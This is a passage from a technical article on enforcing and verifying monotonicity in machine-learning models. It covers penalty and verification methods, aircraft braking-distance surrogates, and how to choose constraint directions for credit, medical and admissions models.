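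They tested the method on law school applications, with 128,000 for training and 40,000 for testing. The predicted chance of admission should not fall as the applicant's score rises on the LSAT, the standard American law school entrance test. For each applicant in the test set, they varied the LSAT score in equal steps from 120 to 180 and recorded whether the prediction ever fell.

| Model | Test accuracy | Applicants with no fall | Average slope in LSAT score |
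|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | 75.24% | 44% | 0.14 |
| Lattice | 74.87% | 100% | 0 |
| PenDer | 74.87% | 100% | 0.07 |

PenDer's 100% was measured on a grid of test points and does not guarantee that the constraint holds everywhere. The lattice is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint, but it did so with predictions that did not change with LSAT score, which an admissions committee probably would not want. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference between the models. The lattice's flat response probably reflects how the researchers set it up, since lattices can represent steep responses as easily as flat ones.

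The same approach can control curvature by penalising second derivatives. On used-car data, Gupta, Marla and colleagues required the predicted price to fall as mileage rose, but at a slowing rate. Their model's average error was $1,982, compared with $2,080 for a lattice and $1,941 for an unconstrained network.

Salim and colleagues object that such penalties have no reference for correct behaviour. In each training batch, their method, DIM, fits a straight line to the model's predictions as a function of the constrained input. It then sorts the examples by prediction and penalises every step where the prediction rises by less than the line.

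DIM can penalise a model that has no violations, because neighbours in the sorted list can differ in all their inputs. Suppose a model predicts trips by adding a commuter index and a jobs index. Four routes have commuter and jobs values of (0, 0), (0, 0.9), (1, 0) and (1, 0.9), so the predictions are 0, 0.9, 1 and 1.9. The fitted line for commuters has a slope of 1. Between the second and third routes, the line rises by 1 but the prediction rises by only 0.1, so DIM penalises the model even though it is monotone in both inputs. DIM can also miss violations. If predicted trips fall steadily as commuters increase, the fitted line matches the fall at every step, so the penalty is zero.

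Salim and colleagues tested DIM on ride-hailing trips between 67,498 pairs of Chicago census tracts. They trained four kinds of network, constrained one of five inputs at a time, and reported the best of five penalty weights for each combination. The mean squared error on test data fell in 19 of the 20 combinations, by up to 36%, but the mean absolute error rose in 8 of them. Picking the best of five runs would produce some apparent gains even if the penalty had no effect. The errors also vary erratically with the weight: for the simplest network, with home-to-work commuters as the constrained input, the squared error was 14.4 without a penalty, 12.3 at a weight of 0.2 and 21.0 at 0.4. DIM may reduce overfitting, but lower error is not evidence that the network is monotone.

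### Where to place the sample points

Sampling at the training points concentrates the penalty where real cases are common, but few of those points lie in the tails, where violations are most likely.

Liu and colleagues instead draw 1,024 new points at every training step, spread evenly over the whole permitted range. In the one-input example, about 100 would land in the dip. Uniform sampling becomes much less effective with many inputs. Suppose a dip occurs only when ten inputs are all in the top 30% of their ranges. That region is 0.3¹⁰ of the volume, or about six millionths, so a point lands in it roughly once every 165 steps. With twenty such inputs, it would take about 28 million steps. For the Blog Feedback data, which has hundreds of inputs, Liu and colleagues added a layer that compresses the free inputs into ten numbers.

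Uniform sampling also produces many impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. The network may lose accuracy on real applicants to avoid violations that could never affect anyone. Sampling from a distribution fitted to the data, as in the 1996 work on hints, is a compromise, but it too will rarely produce points in the tails.

### Proving that no violation exists

Plotting a trained network's output against each constrained input can miss violations of monotonicity. Liu and colleagues trained a network on the COMPAS data with a slope penalty and found a defendant whose predicted risk rose with each of the four conviction counts when they were plotted separately. Yet the network gave the same defendant a higher risk for another set of counts that were all equal or lower. Somewhere between the two records, an increase in a single count must lower the predicted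 risk, but none of the plots covered that point.

Verification covers every point in a stated region. In a ReLU network, each neuron is either on, passing its weighted sum to the next layer, or off, with an output of zero. For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ), the slope in input k is

Σᵢ aᵢ wᵢₖ zᵢ,

where zᵢ is 1 if neuron i is on and 0 if it is off. A solver looks for the point x in the region where this slope is lowest, subject to conditions that tie each zᵢ to x. This is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the lowest slope is zero or more, the network is monotone in that input throughout the region.

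The income example is small enough to check by hand. Its three neurons contribute 2, −3 and 3 to the slope when they are on.

| Income | Neurons that are on | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | first | 2 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | first and second | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| 0.6 to 1 | all three | 2 − 3 + 3 = 2 |

Three neurons have eight on–off combinations, but only these three combinations occur at incomes above zero. If only the second neuron were on, the slope would be −3, but it is never on while the first is off. The lowest slope is therefore −1, so the check fails.

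If the network fails the check, Liu and colleagues multiply λ by ten and retrain, repeating until it passes. Suppose this changes the contributions in the example to 2, −1.5 and 1.5. The slopes become 2, 0.5 and 2, all positive, which proves that the score never falls as income rises. The network still has a negative weight, so a rule that allowed only non-negative weights would have excluded it. Negative weights are common in certified networks. In one, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from constrained inputs to the output had a negative product of weights.

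A solver can also stop early and return a lower bound on the slope. One way to get a bound quickly is to let each zᵢ take any value between 0 and 1. For the corrected network, this gives a bound of −0.5, although the true minimum is 0.5. A bound of zero or more would have proved that the network is monotonic, but a negative bound doesn't show whether it is.

Liu and colleagues checked networks with 100 hidden neurons in under four seconds on a 48-core computer. Deeper networks are much harder to check, because the slope contains a product of on–off variables for every path. Three hidden layers of 20 neurons have 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 paths, and Liu and colleagues say that current solvers cannot verify even a network of this size within about an hour. They therefore divide a deep network into blocks of two layers, penalise violations in each block and verify the blocks separately. If every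 block is monotone, so is the whole network. The method can still reject a monotone network, because a monotone network can contain blocks that are not monotone.

### Learning from counterexamples

A solver that checks a network can also help correct it, because each violation it finds shows where a correction is needed. Sivaraman and colleagues' tool, COMET, uses these violations in two ways.

During training, the solver searches for violations around each training example, as it did for the heart disease patients, and the worst ones become new training examples. In classification, each new example takes the label of the original. In regression, the original and new examples are all labeled with the average of the model's predictions for them. Because the search starts from real examples, it avoids many of the unrealistic cases that uniform sampling produces.

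Retraining reduced the number of test cases with violations by 62% on average. In the heart disease data, the number of patients with violations fell from 49 to 7 when only blood pressure was constrained, but only from 60 to 40 when cholesterol was constrained as well. Retraining often improved predictions too. On Boston house prices, the squared error fell from 14.4 to 11.7 when the network was retrained on violations of the crime-rate constraint. But when Sivaraman and colleagues chose the retrained network with the fewest violations, instead of the lowest training error, it did worse on test data than the original network with its outputs corrected.

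That correction is the second use, and it does provide a guarantee. When someone applies, the solver searches all equal or lower values of the constrained inputs, with the other inputs fixed, and the applicant receives the highest score it finds. This is the upper envelope of the network:

f⁺(x) = max f(x′), over all x′ that are no higher than x in the constrained inputs and equal to x in the others.

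Raising a constrained input only adds candidates to the search, so the maximum cannot fall. The lower envelope takes the lowest score over equal or higher values instead. For the original income example, the results are:

| Income | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Upper envelope | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
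| Lower envelope | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

When several inputs are constrained, the solver must vary them all together. If it searched along one input at a time, raising income would change which points it checks along the other inputs, and those points might no longer include the earlier maximum.

Sivaraman and colleagues use whichever envelope fits the training data better. In lending, the choice also affects whether corrections favor the lender or the applicant, since the upper envelope never lowers an applicant's creditworthiness score and the lower one never raises it. The envelope did not reduce the heart disease network's accuracy, but it raised the squared error on the Auto MPG data with three constrained inputs from 9.33 to 9.63. Retraining the network before applying the envelope reduced the final error to 8.81.

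The drawback is that every prediction requires a solver. For an Auto MPG network with three layers of 12 neurons, this added a few seconds to each prediction. Searching the whole input space for the worst violating pair took 48 minutes, because neither point was fixed in advance. The time per prediction grows with the size of the network, so the method suits a small network that scores loan applications better than one that must respond in milliseconds.

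### Checking simple bounds instead of the network

Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2025), in *SMiLE*, avoid checking a complex network by enclosing it between two simple ones. The complex network computes h(x), and the simple networks compute a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x). If h(x) lies outside the bounds, the model replaces it with the nearer bound, and a linear formula turns the result into the output. (In general, h has several components, each with its own bounds.)

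Monotonicity relates two inputs, so the solver searches for a pair x′ ≤ x″ that could receive outputs in the wrong order. It checks every value between the bounds at each point, without using h. If none of those values can produce a violation, the real network can't either.

Training has three phases. In the first, the complex network and both bounds learn to fit the data, which helps keep the bounds from crossing. In the second, the solver supplies violating pairs, and the penalty on them grows as long as they remain. In the third, the algorithm changes the weights as little as possible until the solver proves no violation is left. If the solver runs out of time, it still gives an upper limit on the size of any violation.

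For monotonicity, however, ignoring h severely limits which models can be certified. The condition x′ ≤ x″ allows the two inputs to be identical. If the bounds there are 0.4 and 0.6, the solver can assign 0.6 to one copy and 0.4 to the other, which counts as a violation. The proof can therefore succeed only if the bounds coincide, within the solver's tolerance, wherever they affect the output. The certified model is then a simple monotone function, and the complex network has no effect on its predictions. This problem does not arise for properties that allow some change in the output, such as a rule that changing only a person's recorded race may move the score by at most 0.2.

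Francobaldi and colleagues tested monotonicity on nine artificial tasks with one input, using curves of the form y = x + α sin(ωx). Eight of these curves fall in places, so a monotone model cannot match them exactly. The method reached zero violations on all nine tasks. This confirms that the training procedure can find a certified solution, but one-input tasks provide little evidence about how it would perform on a credit model with twenty inputs.

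### How hard verification is

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves that checking a ReLU network for monotonicity is co-NP-complete. This puts it in the same class as certifying robustness, which means proving that small changes to an input cannot alter the network's decision. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof. Here the proof is a pair of inputs that violates monotonicity, which anyone can check by running the network twice. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in the class, so some monotone networks probably have no short proof that they are monotone.

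The argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. Take a formula built from true-or-false variables and ask whether any assignment makes it true. Wurm constructs a ReLU network g(z) with outputs between 0 and 1 that is zero everywhere if no such assignment exists and positive somewhere if one does. A further input t, between 0 and 1, then gives the network

M(z, t) = ReLU(g(z) − t).

If g is zero everywhere, M is always zero, so it is monotone in t. If g(z) = c > 0 for some z, M falls from c to 0 as t rises from 0 to c. So a fast test for monotonicity would also be a fast test for whether any such formula can be true, and most computer scientists believe no fast test exists.

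Wurm notes that the result for ReLU networks was already known from research on extracting rules from networks. The 2026 proof gives an explicit construction and extends to other activations. For sigmoid networks, the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a statement about polynomials holds for all real numbers, which researchers believe is harder than the ReLU problem. Liu and colleagues can still verify some sigmoid networks by bounding the activation's slope with step functions, but a failed check may only mean that the steps were too coarse.

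In the worst case, each additional neuron doubles the number of on–off combinations, so 100 neurons have about 10³⁰. Liu and colleagues' four-second checks show that trained networks can be far easier to verify, because a solver can rule out large groups of combinations at once. The theorem implies that, unless P = NP, no solver will be fast on every network, and that success on small networks does not guarantee success on larger ones. It does not set a maximum size for the networks a solver can verify.

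Modellers can make a proof easier by keeping the network small and the region narrow. In the income example, all three neurons are on between 0.6 and 1, so there are no on/off combinations to search. A proof is most worthwhile where a rare violation could do real harm, as in aircraft and in security classifiers, where attackers look for violations.

### Predicting an aircraft's braking distance

Aviation authorities have approved detailed physical models of how far an aircraft travels before it stops. These models usually need too much memory and computing power to run on board, according to *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022). Airbus researchers have therefore studied a surrogate, a small neural network trained to imitate the approved model.

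Vidot, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs*, analysed whether a network that predicts an aircraft's braking distance is monotone. The constrained inputs are discrete and presumably describe the condition of the aircraft's four brakes. If so, the predicted distance should never get shorter when a brake's condition is worse and everything else is the same. Discrete inputs have no slope to check, so the solver compares the network's outputs at two inputs.

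The analysis measures how much of the input space contains violations, which Vidot and colleagues call the "Non-Monotonic Space Coverage". It divides the space into cells and uses a mixed-integer solver to bound the volume where monotonicity fails. Suppose there are 100 cells of equal size, and the solver proves that 90 contain no violations, that monotonicity fails throughout 3, and that the other 7 are mixed. Violations then affect between 3% and 10% of the volume. Dividing the mixed cells further narrows this range, so engineers can stop when it is precise enough.

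Vidot and colleagues proved upper and lower limits on how much of the braking network's input space is affected by violations, not that the network is monotone. This is more useful to a certifier than a simple failure because it separates the conditions in which the network provably behaves as required from those in which engineers must retrain it or use something else. Vidot's thesis, *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (2022), also presents a runtime assurance architecture, in which a monitor can switch from a complex component to a simpler, trusted one. With such a monitor, the system could use the network only in the cells that passed.

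The percentage measures volume, not probability, so a cell that makes up 1% of the input space might contain most real landings or none. It also doesn't reflect the size of a violation, which might shorten the predicted distance by a centimetre or by 200 metres.

Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024), in *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, single out partial monotonicity as a property for which future aviation rules may require formal proof. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, also lists it as a requirement for surrogate models. Monotonicity is not enough, since a network that predicted 100 metres for every landing would be monotone. A certifier also needs evidence that the surrogate does not predict a shorter distance than the approved model.

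## Choosing which inputs to constrain

All of these methods enforce whatever directions the modeller supplies, including wrong ones. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO published home equity loan applications as a public challenge, with a list of directions for the inputs. A tutorial for the software toolkit AI Explainability 360 reproduces the list, which gives 18 of the 23 inputs a direction for at least part of their range. Two of the directions look like mistakes, since they require predicted risk to fall as the number of an applicant's accounts that were ever 60 or 90 days overdue rises. The code in *Rethinking Log Odds* (2022) uses the opposite direction for both.

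A lender that copied the published list might not notice the problem from its test results. The tutorial's logistic model classified 72.6% of test applicants correctly without either count, which suggests that the other inputs contain most of the same information.

### Where the directions come from

Koklev chose constraint directions for the five credit datasets using economic reasoning, earlier credit research and evidence from the training data, and left an input unconstrained if the evidence was mixed. Koklev did not use the test data to choose directions, because it could then no longer show how well they hold for new borrowers.

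Legal rules can leave lenders to choose which inputs to constrain and in which direction. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) calls monotonicity constraints essential to the legal requirements for lending models, but the European transparency rules that Koklev cites do not list inputs or directions.

Data can also leave the direction of an effect unclear. In *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, Kriuk (2026) trained unconstrained models to classify fires, using 15 training sets, and measured how their predictions changed with temperature, humidity, wind and rain. Of the 60 resulting estimates, 53 had the direction given in textbooks, but the 95% interval excluded zero in only 13. Rain was the least clear, with the wrong sign in 6 of its 15 estimates. When Kriuk divided the fires into four categories instead of three, rain had the expected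 sign in all 15, and every interval excluded zero. An unclear estimate may therefore result more from how the researcher defined the outcome than from real uncertainty about the direction.

### Claims about the world and claims about decisions

"Risk should rise with missed payments" can be a factual claim that, among otherwise identical borrowers, those who have missed more payments default more often. It can also be a normative claim that a lender ought not to reward anyone for missing a payment, whatever the default rates are.

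Data can refute only the factual claim behind a constraint. Suppose a lender, for the sake of fairness, requires that predicted risk never fall as missed payments increase. If borrowers with two missed payments turned out to default less than those with one, the lender would learn how much accuracy the constraint sacrifices, but not that the constraint is wrong.

Chen and Zhang give both a factual and a normative reason for wanting a recent missed payment to count at least as heavily as an old one. The factual reason is that old information usually predicts less. The normative reason is that people deserve forgiveness and a chance to improve, so the rule should hold even if the data suggest the opposite. They compare the rule to the practice of removing a delinquency from a credit record after about seven years.

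Normative arguments often rest on factual assumptions too. Chen and Zhang expect people to behave better if old mistakes count for less, which a study could test. A negative result would weaken that part of their case but not the argument from forgiveness.

Calling both fairness rules and assumptions about the world "domain knowledge" hides the difference between them. People may then think that conflicting data refute a fairness rule, or keep a mistaken assumption despite evidence that should overturn it.

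### When the true curve is U-shaped

Some risks are high at both ends of an input's range. *Body-mass index and all-cause mortality* (Global BMI Mortality Collaboration, 2016) studied almost four million people who had never smoked and had no known chronic disease. Body-mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. The collaboration compared age- and sex-adjusted death rates in nine BMI bands with the rate in the 22.5–25 band.

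The table shows what happens if a modeller applies isotonic regression to these ratios, weighting each band by its number of people.

| BMI | 15–18.5 | 18.5–20 | 20–22.5 | 22.5–25 | 25–27.5 | 27.5–30 | 30–35 | 35–40 | 40–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (thousands) | 114 | 231 | 839 | 1,076 | 821 | 429 | 331 | 81 | 30 |
| Observed ratio | 1.51 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 1.45 | 1.94 | 2.76 |
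| Best increasing fit | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 1.45 | 1.94 | 2.76 |
| Best decreasing fit | 1.51 | 1.13 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 |

The increasing constraint pools the first four bands, so the estimated excess mortality of underweight people falls from 51% to 4%. A decreasing constraint hides the danger of severe obesity. The increasing fit still explains about 86% of the variation between bands because underweight people make up only 3% of the sample.

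The modeller can leave BMI unconstrained or replace it with two inputs, the amount by which it falls short of 22.5 and the amount by which it exceeds 22.5. The modeller can then require that an increase in either input never lowers the predicted risk. Someone with a BMI of 18, for example, has a shortfall of 4.5 and an excess of zero.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One method learned readable rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below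 average. A hospital that relied on this rule to decide whom to send home could have denied asthmatic patients the treatment that lowered their risk.

The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. They could have corrected the asthma effect in a network, but they had no way to tell what other patterns like it the network had learned.

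Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model with some pairwise terms on records of 14,199 patients from the same project, and it learned the same asthma effect. They suggested either removing the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

A monotonicity constraint would do only the first of these. In a simple additive model, if the best-fitting effect of asthma is negative and the constraint forbids negative effects, the best permitted effect is zero. The model would then predict the same risk for an asthmatic patient as for an otherwise identical patient without asthma. That is safer than predicting a lower risk, but doctors believe an asthmatic patient's risk without hospital care is much higher, and the constraint does not determine how much higher.

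Constraining asthma alone would also leave related patterns in place. In the same model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. If many asthmatic patients also have chronic lung disease, this constraint could even strengthen the lung disease effect, as happened with the duplicate credit records above.

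The hospital needs to know the risk of sending a patient home, but the data record deaths under the care that patients received. Asthma probably raises the risk of death for patients sent home, although it doesn't raise it in the recorded data. Caruana (2022) notes that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions.

*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that retraining the model with a missing input closely correlated with asthma would probably show that asthma itself raises the risk. If that input is the care a patient received, the hospital could use the model to predict what would happen without intensive care. But the prediction would be unreliable if almost all asthmatic patients in the data had received intensive care.

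A constraint is better used on the same model's age input. Predicted risk falls above age 100, where there are very few patients, and Caruana corrects this with a monotonicity constraint in his 2022 slides. The curve also jumps upwards at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues wonder whether retirement, changes in insurance or different treatment of the very old might explain the jumps. Requiring that risk never fall with age does not remove them, because the constraint removes only decreases.

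### Correlated inputs and causes

Constraints hold the other inputs fixed, but raw averages do not. Suppose default rates depend on income and loan size as follows:

| | Loan of 10,000 | Loan of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 40,000 | 4% | 12% |
| Income of 80,000 | 2% | 6% |

For either loan size, doubling income halves the risk of default. Now suppose 90% of the lower earners take the small loan and 90% of the higher earners take the large one. The average default rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 12% = 4.8% for lower earners and 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 6% = 5.6% for higher earners. A modeller who plotted default against income alone would see the rate rise with income and choose the wrong direction for the constraint.

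Chen and Zhang state that if the outcome rises with an input when the other inputs are held fixed, the average outcome must also rise with that input. This is true if the inputs are independent, but it can fail when they are correlated, as the example shows. Checking the direction within groups of similar loans avoids the mistake, as long as each group contains enough people at different incomes.

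A relationship that has the right direction within each group may still not be causal. Higher earners may default less because their jobs are more secure. A one-off bonus would then do little to reduce a borrower's risk, even though the model's response to income would still be monotone. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing inputs can change the curves for the remaining ones, so the curves describe associations in the data.

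The association between BMI and death rate can reverse when confounding is reduced. In the collaboration's crude analysis of all participants, overweight people had a 5% lower death rate than people of normal weight. After the researchers excluded smokers, people with known chronic disease and the first five years of follow-up, overweight people's death rate was 11% higher. Smoking and illness can both reduce weight and shorten life, which made being overweight look protective in the crude analysis.

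The causal effect of low weight on mortality is less certain. *Body mass index and all cause mortality in HUNT and UK Biobank* used genetic differences that affect weight to estimate how weight affects mortality. Among people who had never smoked, it found that mortality always increased with BMI, with no evidence of harm from being underweight. But *Body Mass Index and Risks of More Than 40 Cause‐Specific Mortality*, a study of healthy Chinese women who had never smoked, found higher mortality among those with low BMI.

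A doctor can use the U-shaped association to decide which patients to examine, whatever its cause, since low weight may be a sign of undetected illness. But the doctor needs to know the causal effect of gaining weight before deciding whether to advise a thin patient to do so.

### What the numbers stand for

A constraint applies to the numbers in a dataset, and their order does not always match what the input's name suggests. In the FICO data, negative numbers mark special cases, such as applicants with no valid value for an input. One input is the number of months since the applicant's most recent late payment, and risk must fall as this number rises. An applicant who has never paid late gets a negative code instead.

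If the modeller leaves that code in place, it ranks below zero months, so the constraint treats a spotless record as worse than a late payment this month. The software would not flag this, because the model satisfies the constraint.

*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) scores special codes separately, so that the monotonicity constraint doesn't treat them as ordinary values. Its model includes an external risk estimate, for which higher values are better. Estimates up to 63 add 1.799 points of risk, and those above 80 subtract 1.094. The code −9, which *TIP* (2017) explains as "no credit history", adds 1.094. If −9 were on the same scale as the real estimates, it would have to add at least 1.799 points, because it is lower than all of them.

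The pneumonia data have a similar problem. For 91% of patients the recorded heart rate is 0, meaning that nobody measured it or staff assumed it was normal. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120, and risk is high both at 10–30 and at 125–200. An increasing constraint would correctly allow a low predicted risk at 0, but it would also force the predicted risk for a dangerously slow heart rate to be no higher than for a fast one.

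Some scales are ordered over only part of their range. For example, FICO's direction for an applicant's worst-ever delinquency applies only to codes 2 to 8. The modeller has to give any other code its own yes-or-no input or leave it unconstrained.

### A limit on the accuracy cost

A wrong direction can reduce accuracy, but Kriuk's August 2026 paper proves an upper limit on the loss: a constraint can never cost more accuracy than the constrained inputs are worth. Let R be the lowest error that any model of a given kind can achieve. Then

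0 ≤ R(constrained) − R(unconstrained) ≤ R(without the inputs) − R(unconstrained).

The best model with monotonicity constraints on some inputs is at least as good as the best model that ignores those inputs. A model that ignores an input has a flat response to it, which satisfies both an increasing and a decreasing constraint, so the constrained models include every model that ignores the constrained inputs. Many studies already measure how much accuracy falls when inputs are removed, which is called ablation.

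The result holds for any measure of error and for penalties of any strength, as long as a model that ignores the inputs incurs no penalty. It assumes that the family contains such models, which is true of boosted trees because they can avoid splitting on an input. It also compares the best possible models of each kind, measured the same way on the same population, and training may not find those models.

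Constraining an input in the wrong direction can reduce accuracy as much as removing the input. Suppose x is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the outcome is 1 when x is 0 and 0 when x is 1. An unconstrained model can predict every outcome correctly. If the model's prediction cannot decrease as x increases, the best it can do is be wrong half the time, the same error rate as a model that ignores x.

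Kriuk tested the idea on 26,681 fires in Eurasia, using boosted trees to classify each as a controlled burn, an uncontrolled burn or a wildfire. Kriuk constrained the four weather inputs in directions estimated from the training data, and left latitude and longitude unconstrained when the model had them. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages performance over the three categories (1 is perfect).

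| Test | Unconstrained | Constrained | Weather ignored | Cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With coordinates, random test fires | 0.832 | 0.784 | 0.703 | 0.047 | 0.129 |
| With coordinates, fires in separate regions | 0.603 | 0.585 | 0.560 | 0.018 | 0.043 |
| Without coordinates, random test fires | 0.736 | 0.389 | 0.313 | 0.347 | 0.423 |

The constraints reduced performance about seven times as much when the coordinates were removed. Location alone reached 85% of the full model's score on random test fires, so the full model could do without much of the weather information. A small drop in performance is therefore poor evidence that the constraints' directions are right.

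The outcome may partly explain why the constraints reduce performance so much when the model lacks coordinates. The outcome is the type of fire, and people choose the weather in which they light controlled burns, so there is no strong physical reason for the categories to follow the textbook directions.

Kriuk also used the theory to estimate the smallest difference the experiment could detect. Among 318 pairs of models whose order the theory fixes, 18 were in the wrong order, by up to 0.022. Performance in separate regions was 0.018 worse, which is below this 0.022 threshold and so could be noise. All the runs used a single random seed, and Kriuk expects more seeds would raise the threshold.

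A lender can apply the same check before imposing any constraints, by training one model with the inputs in question and one without. If the two perform almost equally well, the lender cannot tell from accuracy whether the constraints have the right directions. For example, reversing the directions for FICO's counts of overdue accounts might barely reduce accuracy on test data. The reversed constraints could still do serious harm among new applicants for whom the other inputs were less informative, because the limit on lost accuracy applies only to the population on which the lender measures the error.

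The limit also does not protect every group within that population. In the BMI example, a model that ignored weight would give everyone the overall average ratio of 1.13. The increasing fit has only 14% of that model's squared error overall, but it gives underweight people a ratio of 1.04, which is further than 1.13 from their observed ratio of 1.51.

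## Admissions and credit scores that never penalise good conduct

A credit model that is accurate on average can still give a borrower a worse score for paying a bill sooner. Wang and Gupta object to this on ethical grounds, regardless of average results. Most research on fairness in machine learning instead takes a consequentialist approach and compares outcomes between groups, such as the shares of men and women who get loans.

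Wang and Gupta give the example of a model that tells parents how much to pay a babysitter. Most people would find it unfair if five hours of work earned less than four. Changing the average pay of any group of babysitters would not fix this, because the objection is to the order of the two amounts. Similarly, an emergency room may want a rule that a patient never gets lower priority than an otherwise identical patient who has waited less time.

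Under another well-known principle, similar people should receive similar treatment. This principle limits how far two scores may differ, while a monotonicity constraint determines which may be higher. Paying a babysitter one cent less for five hours than for four would satisfy the similarity principle but violate the monotonicity constraint.

Wang and Gupta point out that a monotone model stays monotone whoever applies, whereas a model that treats groups equally in the training data may not do so among new applicants. But the protection covers only the inputs that the modeller has constrained, and modellers cannot directly constrain inputs without an order, such as addresses and photographs.

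### Grades and the bar exam

Wang and Gupta tested the idea on the records of 27,234 American law students. Their models used undergraduate grade point average (GPA) and LSAT score to predict whether a student would pass the bar exam. They supposed that a law school might use the predictions to award places or scholarships.

A two-layer neural network gave students with an LSAT score of 15, on the older scale of 10 to 48, a more favourable prediction if their GPA was 2.7 than if it was 3.5. Among students with a GPA of 2.5, it gave a more favourable prediction for an LSAT score of 10 than for one of 15. Boosted trees and a generalized additive model also penalised some students for better results. Wang and Gupta corrected this in the additive model by constraining it to be increasing in both GPA and LSAT score.

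The models had two inputs and were trained on 19,064 examples, but few of the students had very low scores. The data also include only people whom law schools had admitted. Someone admitted with an LSAT score of 15 probably had other strengths that were not among the model's inputs, so the pass rate among such students may be a poor guide to how other applicants with that score would do.

A reversal can also be a real pattern. Wang and Gupta imagine a large university that gives every student a GPA of 2.7. If its students are able, people with a GPA of 2.7 will pass more often than people with 2.9, and an accurate model will learn this. The constraint prevents the model from scoring a student lower for having a 2.9, but it also prevents the model from using something true about many students with a 2.7. Adding the university as an input would be better for both groups, because the model could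 then compare students graded in the same way.

| Model | Constrained inputs | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | none | 94.93% | 94.89% |
| Additive model | GPA and LSAT | 94.90% | 94.97% |
| Neural network | none | 94.97% | 94.89% |
| Boosted trees | none | 95.04% | 94.80% |

The constrained model has the highest test accuracy, but this means very little. In the full dataset, 94.86% of students passed, so predicting that everyone will pass is about as accurate as any of these models. On the test set of about 5,400 students, the constrained and unconstrained additive models differ by about four correct predictions. A law school choosing between applicants needs a model that ranks them well, which AUC would measure, but Wang and Gupta report only accuracy for this experiment. Their plots are better evidence because they show that even simple two-input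 models can penalise good results.

### Six constraints on a credit card model

In their credit experiment, Wang and Gupta used records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan in 2005. For each month from April to September, the data show how many months behind a customer was, with negative numbers for those who had already paid. They constrained the model so that the predicted risk of default never falls as this number rises.

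The first experiment used only two inputs, marital status and the April repayment record. Just 122 people in the training data were three or more months behind in April, and the unconstrained model predicted a lower risk for customers who were five or six months behind than for those who were two or three months behind. The constraint removed this reversal, and test accuracy barely changed, from 81.55% to 81.60%.

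With all 24 inputs, test accuracy fell from 82.02% without constraints to 80.86% with constraints on the six repayment records. Training accuracy fell only from 82.44% to 82.35%, so Wang and Gupta attributed the larger drop in test accuracy to "the randomness of the sample".

A rough calculation makes this explanation unlikely. The test set was a fifth of the data, or 6,000 people, so a drop of 1.16 percentage points means the constrained model made about 70 more errors. Both models were scored on the same test set, so only people for whom their predictions differed could affect the result. If the predictions differ for n people, the standard error of the difference in errors is at most about √n. For 70 to be within two standard errors, n must be at least 1,225, or about a fifth of the test set. The drop could easily have been chance if each model had been tested on a separate sample, because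 the difference would then have had a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

Disagreement on 1,225 of the 6,000 people seems high for two such similar models. Chen and Ye (2022), in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, fitted comparable models to the same data, and these predicted default for 11% to 12% of test customers. If Wang and Gupta's models predicted default at the same rate, each did so for about 700 of the 6,000, and those two groups would have to barely overlap for the models to disagree on 1,225 people.

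The drop may have come from a poor training run. The constrained model with 24 inputs did better in training than the constrained model with two inputs, but worse on the test data. Constraints usually reduce overfitting, so they are an odd explanation for that pattern. Repeating the training several times would have helped to show whether a poor run was the cause.

Results from other studies of these data differ on whether the constraints reduce predictive performance. Chen and Ye also constrained the six repayment records, using an additive model, and their results show no sign of a loss. The constrained model made 1,287 errors on 7,500 test customers, compared with 1,305 without constraints, and AUC rose from 78.9% to 79.2%. Koklev constrained nine inputs in boosted trees and found that AUC fell by 0.8% in XGBoost and by 1.2% in LightGBM and CatBoost. When Koklev compared the models on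 repeated resamples of the same 9,000 test customers, all three 95% intervals excluded zero, so the loss for boosted trees was small but real.

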